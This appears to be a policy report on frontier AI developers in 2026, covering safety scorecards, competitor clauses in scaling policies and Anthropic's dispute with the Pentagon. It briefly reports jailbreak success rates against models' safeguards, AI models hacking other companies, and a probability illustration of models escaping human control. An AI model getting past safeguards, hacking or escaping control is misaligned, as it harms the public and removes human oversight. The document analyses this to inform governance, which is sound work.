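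These results agree with the AI Safety Index about Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, but not about Google. The index gave Google DeepMind a C+ for assessing risks, the same grade as Anthropic and OpenAI. The Google model its reviewers considered was Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both results can be true, because a company can test a model thoroughly, publish what it finds and still release it with weak safeguards. A customer or regulator who read only the index grade would not have known how cheaply an attacker could get past Gemini's safeguards.

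By November Google had a newer model, but it still trailed OpenAI's in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 78 model releases. A single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 5.7% chance of getting past the safeguards of Gemini 4 Neon, compared with 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried 20 times would have a 69% chance of at least one success against Google's model and 25% against OpenAI's. Gray Swan has its own ties to the industry, since its cofounder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

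Tests of this kind also tend to put open-weight models at the bottom. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reported that they did worst in a comparison of how models behave as agents. This broadly fits the low overall grades of DeepSeek and Mistral, which release many of their models with open weights. But Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, which also release open models, did better on current harms than on most other subjects in the index. Each got a C- on current harms, while Meta got a D- despite its higher overall grade. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai seem to be further behind their rivals in published safety policies than in the safety of their models.

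A model could pass many safety tests by refusing nearly everything, which would make it useless. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), an index launched on December 1, therefore measures both whether models refuse harmful requests and whether they answer harmless ones. But no test of a finished model can show whether its developer would pause training, turn down a military contract or protect an employee who raised concerns. To judge those promises, scorers still depend on documents and the company's record.

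### Disclosure, conduct and motive

Scorecards are most reliable on questions that anyone can answer by checking what a company has published. According to the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic is the only one of nine companies that publishes both a detailed description of how its models should behave and the standing instructions it gives them. OpenAI publishes the description, xAI publishes some of its instructions, and the other six publish neither. These findings show a real difference in what the companies let outsiders see.

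The findings are much less useful for judging conduct that companies keep private. The White House study and the index both rank Anthropic and OpenAI above Google, and Google above Meta, but their agreement means less because both rely heavily on what the companies publish. A company that wrote excellent reports and ignored them could do well in both. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual companies' claims and must assume their official reports are true.

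Motive is even harder to judge. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website, grades OpenAI on its 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, which required the OpenAI Foundation to appoint a director who isn't also on the for-profit company's board. The foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, about six weeks before the deadline. The website concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements "but not the intent," and that the appointment looked like a public relations move. OpenAI may have wanted good publicity, a safety expert on the foundation's board, or both. A scorecard can record the appointment and its date, but they don't show which motive mattered most.

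Better promises would make conduct easier to grade. Wang and colleagues recommend that governments define exactly what counts as keeping a commitment, tailor it to each company's business and require companies to publish evidence. A newer American agreement may not go that far, judging by the title of Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026). External audits could help more. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. If the auditors can publish their findings, scorers will be able to grade some of the conduct they now have to guess at, but otherwise they will be able to record only that each company hired an auditor.

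## The companies' own reasons, and promises that depend on rivals

The companies publish reasons for their positions on safety, and most of those reasons also suit their business. The reasons can still be sincere, because someone who fears AI may choose to work for a company that markets itself as cautious, and someone who distrusts central control may prefer one that gives its models away. The best evidence of sincerity is what a company does when its stated reason conflicts with its commercial interest.

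### Building AI in order to make it safer

Anthropic warns that AI could cause a catastrophe, yet it builds some of the most capable models. Amodei (2026) defends this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that the danger depends on how developers build AI, so a careful company can lower the risk from the whole industry. It can publish safety methods that others adopt, and it can attract staff whom rivals then try to win back by copying its practices. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top." He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He reports that once a few do, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

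Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that a leading company also speeds up the whole field. His account of the recruits is hard to check, and a rival can be interested in a practice without adopting it. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

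The argument also suits Anthropic's business. Its customers are mostly businesses and programmers, who may pay more for a supplier they consider careful. The argument also gives Anthropic a moral reason to build the best models, which would earn it the most money anyway. It is more believable where Anthropic lost money by acting on it, as with the Pentagon contract. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) also sets the goal of making safety a "universal practice backstopped by law," which the company cannot achieve just by growing.

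OpenAI gave a similar reason in its 2018 charter, arguing that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence how the technology affects society. It also promised to stop competing with and start helping any careful project that came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did. That promise depended on rivals too, but it required OpenAI to hold back if a rival behaved well.

More recently OpenAI has emphasized rules that every developer would follow. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarizes a post by OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, and its president Greg Brockman. They proposed a series of capability thresholds, each of which a developer could pass only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. They argued that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors.

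OpenAI has an interest in this proposal, because it would lose fewer customers by pausing if its rivals had to pause too. But it has accepted some of this disadvantage alone, by pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models earlier in 2026. The proposal does not specify the first threshold or how a company would pass it, so nobody can yet tell how much the rules would constrain OpenAI.

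### Competition, curiosity and government work

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework stated that some safeguards would protect society "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection." The passage appears in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit. The point is reasonable for a safeguard such as protecting model weights from theft, since a thief can steal from the least secure company, but it also gives every company a reason to wait for the others.

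In February 2025 Google dropped its promises not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another Google executive, cited global competition and argued that democracies should lead in AI. Google sells cloud computing to governments, so the change allowed it to pursue work it had ruled out.

Musk gave a different kind of reason when he launched xAI in 2023. He argued that the safest AI would be as curious and truthful as possible, because it would find humanity too interesting to destroy. Even if he is right about what a powerful AI would want, that offers no protection against users who want to do harm. His argument suits a company that entered the market late and advertised its Grok chatbot as willing to answer questions that others refuse.

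In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, but by early 2026 Anthropic was refusing terms that xAI had accepted. A company's willingness to risk a contract evidently depends on more than the contract's size, such as its other customers, its staff or its leaders' beliefs.

### Meta and concentrated control

In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg published an essay arguing that the greatest danger from AI is that one company or government will control it. He told Axios, in *Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control*, that he was "more worried about centralization than I am about any of the specific risks" that others discuss. He proposes giving everyone free or affordable access to powerful AI. He also warned that delaying American releases by even a month could help foreign developers get ahead.

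Zuckerberg added that most other developers build AI for companies and governments, so power would shift toward large institutions if those developers led. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, took this as a possible reference to Meta's rivals.

Given its business, Meta could be expected to take much the same position. It makes its money from advertising, and Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that releasing models openly did not undercut its revenue because it did not sell access to them. A free model does undercut companies that sell access, such as Anthropic and OpenAI. In the August essay, Zuckerberg also defended distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's output. Distillation is most useful to companies that are behind, and Chan and Ortutay note that Meta has struggled to keep up with its rivals.

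Meta's conduct only partly fits the stated reason. A company that feared concentration above all would probably keep releasing its best models. Meta stopped releasing open models while it set up a new AI lab, and in August it promised to start releasing some again. It released a small model, Muse Glimmer, and said it would open a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2. Zuckerberg also promised that Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases, but he controls the shareholder votes that elect the board.

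Critics have objected to his motives and his argument. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed with him that open models are important, but told the Associated Press that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, pointed out that AI models, including Meta's, had recently hacked other companies at least three times, and asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable.

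Spreading AI widely would make it harder for one group to dominate. But if a model could help a small group build a biological weapon, giving it to everyone would also give it to that group. Zuckerberg may be right that concentrated power is the greater danger, but misuse could still require safeguards.

### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to seek regulatory capture, which means getting the government to make rules that serve a company instead of the public. He also blamed it for state regulation that he said was hurting startups. Amodei replied that California's Senate Bill 53, which Anthropic had supported, required safety frameworks only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. He added that many startups were Anthropic's customers, so it would gain nothing by hurting them.

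This is a good answer on startups, but the law may still have burdened Anthropic less than some of its large rivals, because Anthropic already published a safety framework. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei gives a different reason for supporting that law and similar ones in New York and Illinois. He argues that until recently nobody knew enough about the dangers to write detailed rules, and that disclosure would provide the evidence for better ones.

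By June 2026 he thought the dangers were clear enough for binding rules. He proposed that outside experts test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Anthropic's models would have to pass the same tests, and the company promised substantial money to support the proposal.

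However, the power to reverse a release would affect some developers more than others. Anthropic could comply by switching off access to a Claude model, while Meta or Mistral could not recall an open model that people had already downloaded. Sacks's theory predicts that Anthropic would support such a rule. But a regulator with no commercial interest might want the same power, and might especially want to test open models before release because nobody can recall them afterward.

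Some of Anthropic's other requests are harder to explain as regulatory capture. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) asks that any compulsory safety reviews try to spare smaller developers unnecessary work. In November Amodei proposed legal limits on the speed of AI development, which would probably restrain the most advanced companies first, including his own. Sacks, a venture capitalist, had interests too, since lighter regulation tends to help the kind of startups venture capitalists fund.

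### Marginal risk and competitor clauses

A competitor clause is a term in a company's policy that lets the company relax a safeguard, or not pause, because of what rivals do. Companies usually justify these clauses by appealing to marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. Suppose rivals' models already give a terrorist group a 10% chance of building a weapon. If a new model with equally weak safeguards leaves the chance at 10%, its marginal risk is zero, even though it would be very dangerous if it were the only such model.

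A developer can also compare its model with what people can do unaided, with the models of an earlier year, or with its own previous model. Williams and colleagues accept that marginal risk is generally a sensible measure, and object mainly to using competitors' models as the baseline. They note that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it weaken its safety measures by pointing out that a competitor had killed more passengers.

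In October 2025 they found that at least six of thirteen published frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors. The six belonged to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Microsoft compares its models with "currently available open-weights models," among other tools, and Amazon with existing tools in general. The other four companies' terms are more specific:

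| Policy | What rivals must have done | Who decides | What the company may then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Developed or released a model with a dangerous ability and without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | Lower its own safeguards for that ability |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Reached a danger threshold, or come close to it, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic | Lower the safeguards it had required of itself |
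| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Come close to Anthropic in capability without all showing that their most powerful models are safe | Anthropic | Continue without a delay it would otherwise owe |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Made a similarly capable model public with weaker security | Google DeepMind | Lower the security level for its own model |
| Meta, February 2025 | Made the same kind of attack possible with another model | Meta | Treat its own model as below the "critical" level |

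In every case the company that would benefit from relaxing a safeguard also decides whether its rivals' conduct allows it.

OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, had no competitor clause, but the company added one in April 2025. To lower its safeguards under that clause, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and provide evidence that its safeguards are still stronger than the rival's.

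Constantin (2026) reported on August 18, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising this framework, so the clause may change. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from the same day, OpenAI cited the incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might be capable of very serious cyberattacks.

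Two weeks later OpenAI was still applying the existing framework. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI gave Astra the company's first "Critical" rating, the highest level, and promised stronger safeguards. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. It is encouraging that OpenAI strengthened its safeguards when its own model became more dangerous, but this is weak evidence of what it would do if a careless rival had released such a model first.

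Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, had no competitor clause either. In February 2025 the company wrote that adopting its safety protocols at all "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols." It removed that sentence in September 2025 but kept a narrower clause on security.

Meta's February 2025 framework classed a model as "critical" only if some catastrophic attack "would not occur without this particular model." Read literally, this means that if two companies had models that could each enable the same attack, neither model would be critical. If every developer used this definition, each could point to the others, and none would have to stop. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the definition in practice. Meta has since published a more detailed framework, but by July 2026 Meta and Google DeepMind were among the four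 developers that had retreated from their pledges to pause.

### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Anthropic's competitor clause began as a narrow exception. In 2023 the company wrote that it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency," for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it, but only after consulting governments. In October 2024 it widened the exception to cover any developer that was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, but it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

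Before Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on February 24, 2026, the company promised strong future safeguards but could lower them if rivals were careless. It now promises weaker ones, which it will strengthen if its rivals are careful or far behind. It still promises to keep its existing protections, including filters meant to block help with biological weapons, whatever others do. But it turned some of its plans for more powerful models, such as protecting them from theft by hostile states, into recommendations for the whole industry.

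Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem, in which each company's best choice depends on what the others do. It argued that if one developer paused while the rest continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

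The new policy still commits Anthropic to delaying a "highly capable" model in two situations. Roughly, a model counts as highly capable if it could replace Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
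- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

One careless rival with a comparable model is enough to keep both commitments from applying. Suppose five competitors are close to Anthropic, and each has a 90% chance of being able to show that its models are safe. If these chances are independent, the probability that all five can do so is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. In the other 41% of cases, at least one cannot, and Anthropic would not be obliged to delay.

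Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguard that is much better than its own and would cost no more to adopt. It does not promise to delay a model to do so.

The company has revised the policy four times since February. In April it added that it might pause even when neither commitment applied. In July, in version 3.4, it clarified what counts as "highly capable." If AI speeds up research but other causes slow it by as much, the doubling test is not met. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on December 2. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company is planning a separate policy on the pace of development, so a further change may come soon.

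Anthropic has also set rules for using marginal risk as an argument. If it goes ahead partly because rivals are creating similar dangers, and it considers the industry's overall risk high, it must publish its comparison with those rivals and describe its efforts to get the government to act. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust that elects most of the directors must both approve. These checks make it harder for executives to use the argument casually, but Anthropic's own governing bodies apply them.

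### GovAI's objections

Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can tell when it is safe to relax a safeguard. The company would have to know what a rival's model can do, and companies have trouble knowing even what their own models can do. For example, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger protections before it had established whether the model needed them.

The company would also have to know how good the rival's safeguards are. The rival may keep them secret for security or commercial reasons, and outside testing may not reveal them all. A company under competitive pressure may also overrate its own safeguards and underrate its rivals'.

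A company could judge its rival correctly and still be wrong to think that relaxing its own safeguards would add no risk. For misuse, relaxing them adds no risk only if attackers know about the rival's weaker model, can easily switch to it, and would gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues think people could probably switch easily in most cases, but that a second model would probably still help attackers, because they can combine models with different strengths.

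Other dangers grow with the number of users or models. If a chatbot sometimes gives harmful medical advice, a second one with the same fault will harm more people. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2%, and with ten such models it is almost 10%. If an eleventh developer added another, each of the eleven could say that its own model added less than one percentage point.

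The brief also warns companies about lawsuits. A company that recognizes a danger, installs a safeguard and then removes it because a rival has none will struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. Williams and colleagues compare such a company to one of five mine operators who each exposed the same worker to asbestos, when exposure at any two of the mines would have caused the disease. Each operator could argue that its precautions would have made no difference, but courts in some countries would hold all five liable.

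According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's code of practice seems to let companies use open models as a baseline when deciding how well to protect their own models from theft. The code is less clear on whether they may use competitors as a baseline for other safeguards.

### How small increases add up

Companies can also raise risk a long way through steps that each look small. Suppose each new release may be up to 10% riskier than the last one on the market, and the original level of risk is 100:

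| Release | Risk | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the original level |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| Second | 121 | 10% | 21% |
| Third | 133.1 | 10% | 33% |

After ten releases, the risk would be about 2.6 times the original level. This can happen even if every company follows the rule in good faith, because each compares its model with the latest baseline, which previous releases have raised. Williams and colleagues compare the public to a frog that does not notice the water slowly heating up. They also describe a faster version, in which one company drops a safeguard and the others quickly do the same to avoid falling behind.

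The real policies contain no figure like 10%. OpenAI requires that the overall risk not "meaningfully" increase, and Anthropic's older clause referred to a "small" increase. A company could reasonably apply either word to each of the three steps in the table.

A fixed baseline would prevent the drift. If no release could be more than 10% riskier than the original level, the rule would allow the first release and block the second. Anthropic uses a similar baseline in one definition. To decide whether a model can help design new biological weapons, it considers what people could do with only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival also limits the drift, because it prevents OpenAI from becoming the riskiest company. But OpenAI could still relax its safeguards until they were only slightly better than the worst.

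### The case for conditional promises

The main defense of competitor clauses is that a lone pause may give the lead to less careful companies. Those companies would then build the most powerful models, while the company that paused would lose influence, revenue and the chance to do safety research on the latest systems. In the assurance game, a firm that expects its rivals not to cooperate does better by not cooperating either. Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals is close to what such a firm would offer.

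Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, mostly accept this defense. Both also worked on the GovAI brief, so they did not start out friendly to competitor clauses. They disliked the new policy at first but became more positive about it. They reason that if a careless rival was moving ahead, Anthropic could have kept its old promise and fallen behind, or used the promise's escape clause, which would have tempted the company to understate how much risk it was adding. They think it was better to drop the promise openly and publish regular reports on the company's risks and goals.

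The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model was dangerous, since crossing a threshold could have required very expensive safeguards or a pause. If the new policy removes that incentive, Anthropic's risk reports may be more honest. But the company writes them itself, and outside review is required only in limited circumstances.

A conditional promise binds least when the public needs it most. Anthropic has promised to be careful if all other developers are, but the promise may not apply if one of them is reckless, which is when the danger is higher. Williams and Freund add that a real pause would have shown the public that Anthropic considered the risk serious, and might have pushed governments to act. They doubt that reporting an unacceptable risk would have the same effect if the company released the model anyway.

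The defense also gets weaker each time a company uses it. Having a careful company in the lead benefits the public only to the extent that it is more careful than the companies behind it, and that difference shrinks if it relaxes its safeguards to keep up. A company that matched its least careful rival in every respect could no longer argue that its leadership made anyone safer. Anthropic and OpenAI's argument therefore depends on the safeguards they promise to keep whatever their rivals do.

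Breaking a promise does harm even when the promise was a mistake. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but argues that people should still hold the company accountable. Williams and Freund note that the escape clause had always been there, and that Anthropic failed to correct people who thought its pledge was binding. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return.

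Anthropic's delay in November 2026 suggests that a company can hold back alone for a while. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with the company's progress by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company is also pausing the general release of new advanced models. Amodei presented both steps as voluntary and unilateral.

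A company with a lead of a few months can delay six weeks and stay ahead, so a delay of that length does not refute the argument against pausing alone. A delay of a year might let rivals overtake it. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development altogether both infeasible and undesirable. In September, Sacks challenged Anthropic to slow down alone, and the company has now partly done so, but for much less time than its warnings might seem to justify.

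### When a rival says nothing

A developer with a competitor clause may drop a safeguard if it misreads a rival's silence, which has more practical consequences than a journalist publishing the same mistake.

A rival's silence can keep a company's commitment in force or release the company from it, depending on what has to be proved. Suppose a rival has a very powerful model and publishes nothing about its safeguards. Under OpenAI's 2025 clause, OpenAI would have to confirm that the rival's safeguards were weaker before relaxing its own. The silence doesn't confirm that, so OpenAI should leave its safeguards in place. Under Anthropic's current policy, Anthropic promises to match its competitors' safeguards, and to delay until it can, only if it has strong evidence that all its competitors are careful. A silent rival has not provided that evidence, so the promise does not apply.

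Google DeepMind's clause is harder to apply to a rival that has published little about its security, because the company would have to compare the rival's security with its own. Meta's old definition depended on what other models could do, so a rival's silence about its safeguards would have made no difference.

A careful company can therefore weaken another company's safeguards by keeping its own safeguards secret. Suppose Anthropic has five competitors, and four publish convincing evidence that their models are safe. The fifth is just as careful but publishes nothing, perhaps because its security team fears that details would help thieves. Anthropic would then have no obligation to delay, though it would have had one if the fifth company had published too.

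Anthropic also has little commercial reason to look for the missing evidence, since finding it could force the company to delay a valuable model. An outside evaluator with access to several developers could supply the evidence without publishing the details. Developers could also test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, although such tests reveal more about how a model behaves than about how well its owner protects it from theft.

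## The 2026 Pentagon dispute

In early 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense argued publicly over whether a company may limit how the military uses its AI. OpenAI, Google and xAI were negotiating with the same officials at the time, so anything they said about Anthropic could affect their own contracts.

### The demand and the refusal

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Much of the chronology in this section comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI won similar awards that summer.

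Anthropic's terms for the military were already looser than its ordinary ones. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem at first. While they were in force, it cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting.

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Defense Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's new AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI, so Anthropic's rivals faced the same demand.

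Dario Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. On surveillance, he argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given how grave a mistake could be. A better model might remove his objection about weapons, but the one about surveillance would remain until the law changed.

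The department had a practical reason to keep negotiating. Claude was then the only model available in its classified systems, and a senior official admitted to Axios that replacing it would be massively disruptive. When Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable," but said the department had many other vendors "that have never raised" them.

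Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. Judge Lin later pointed out that the two threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

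Amodei refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department what it wanted. He had repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain label and barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic." He signed the formal determination on March 3. Under Secretary Emil Michael had written the department's four pages of reasons three days after the public announcement. On March 4 Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and told him, "I think we are very close here."

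### What the rivals said and signed

The rivals' positions changed quickly, and one of them changed within about a day:

| Date in 2026 | Company | Position |
|---|---|---|
| By February 19 | xAI | Accepted "all lawful use" at any level of secrecy, according to a source, but did not answer reporters |
| February 19 | OpenAI | Said that classified work would require a new or modified agreement |
| February 19 | Google | Declined to comment |
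| February 26 | OpenAI | Told its staff that it had the same red lines as Anthropic and still wanted a deal |
| February 27 | OpenAI | Announced an agreement with the Pentagon |
| Early March | Amazon | Its chief executive had reportedly declined to take Anthropic's side in a meeting with Hegseth |
| March | Microsoft | Supported Anthropic in court under its own name |
| By May | Google | Agreed to "any lawful purpose" |

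Of these companies, only Google kept quiet for long about terms it had not yet accepted. It may have wanted to avoid antagonizing either officials or its own engineers. In 2018, it abandoned Project Maven, a military program that used AI to analyze drone footage, after a damaging fight with its staff.

OpenAI's position is the most revealing because the company stated it before signing a contract. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* quotes a memo to staff in which Altman named three "main red lines": no mass surveillance, no autonomous lethal weapons, and humans in the loop for high-stakes automated decisions. He wanted a contract that allowed all uses except those "unlawful or unsuited to cloud deployments," and gave domestic surveillance and autonomous offensive weapons as examples.

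A source told Axios that OpenAI hoped to enforce this by keeping its models in data centers and out of weapons themselves, continuing to improve its monitoring, and having researchers with security clearances track how the military used the models. The table compares these safeguards with what an "all lawful purposes" term alone would still allow.

| OpenAI's red line | Safeguard it sought | What could still happen |
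|---|---|---|
| No mass surveillance | An exception in the contract, and monitoring | Without the exception, an agency could use a model to combine records it had obtained legally |
| No autonomous lethal weapons | Keeping models in the cloud | A weapon with a data link could still take instructions from a model |
| Humans in the loop for high-stakes decisions | Cleared researchers who advise on risks | Officials could ignore the advice |

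Keeping a model in the cloud would do nothing to prevent its use for surveillance, because data centers are well suited to sorting through millions of records. Much therefore depended on whether the contract ruled out surveillance.

OpenAI reached its agreement in a hurry, without the constraints that Anthropic had sought. The agreement apparently included some technical safeguards, since Amodei told his staff that day that OpenAI's "safety layer" was "safety theater." He was speaking as a competitor who had just lost the business. Still, Altman had called mass surveillance a red line, and a promise to obey the law is weaker than that red line if the law permits some mass surveillance.

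OpenAI did limit its role when the Pentagon invited bids for autonomous drone software. It offered only to translate spoken commands into digital instructions, and left out drone control, weapon integration and the choice of targets. xAI was the only frontier developer to bid for the whole task.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had relied on two laws, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, could hear a challenge to one of them. The courts reached opposite results.

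| Date in 2026 | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Federal trial court, California | Blocked the label under one law, the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic |
| April 8 | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the label under the other law |
| August 27 | Federal trial court, California | Ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the label by two votes to one |

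Judge Lin's March order was a preliminary injunction, which preserves the earlier state of affairs while a case goes on. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. In April, the D.C. Circuit's judges accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm," as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported. But the country was by then at war with Iran, and the judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court control over how the military obtains AI during a conflict, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

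In August Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its speech. In his memo, Michael had complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press," and nobody in the government had raised a supply chain risk until the disagreement became public. The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused privately. Lin thought the evidence suggested otherwise, since Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years without complaint.

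She also found little evidence for the Pentagon's technical fears. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. But Anthropic showed that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the military had installed it, and the government did not rebut this. Government agencies had also begun using or discussing Mythos, Anthropic's new model, in the spring, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage.

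The D.C. Circuit's ruling depended on whether a supply chain risk under a 2018 law requires bad intent. The law covers anyone who might sabotage a system or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile states and other bad actors in mind. CCIA, a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic in the case, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority read "manipulate" neutrally, as close to "control." On that reading, a supplier can be a risk because of what it does, whatever its motives.

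The majority also rejected the free speech claim. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

Both results are in force, which is possible because they concern different laws. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them, but Lin's judgment still blocks the wider bans. In September the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products and had removed them from Maven Smart System, a data-analysis system built by the defense contractor Palantir. Officials had ordered the removal in early March and allowed 180 days for it, so the department roughly met its own deadline.

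On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it because the court has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those cases show that the court is willing to overturn such rulings, but they don't indicate how often it declines to rehear them.

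### What the stand cost

The contract is the smallest part of what the dispute cost Anthropic. It was worth at most $200 million over two years, an average of $25 million a quarter. Growth rates in Anthropic's later securities filing imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so the contract could have supplied about half of one percent of that. About eight months of the two years had already passed, so if the payments were evenly spread, at most about $133 million remained.

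Anthropic told the courts that it feared much larger losses. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* quotes Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, who acknowledged that customers might read the ban more narrowly than Hegseth had announced it.

| Item | Amount | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of the Pentagon contract | Up to about $133 million | Yes |
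| Work for the Pentagon in 2026 | Hundreds of millions of dollars at risk | Probably much of it, since the Pentagon removed Claude |
| All of Anthropic's business in 2026 | "Multiple billions" at risk | Probably not in full, since the court in California blocked the wider bans |
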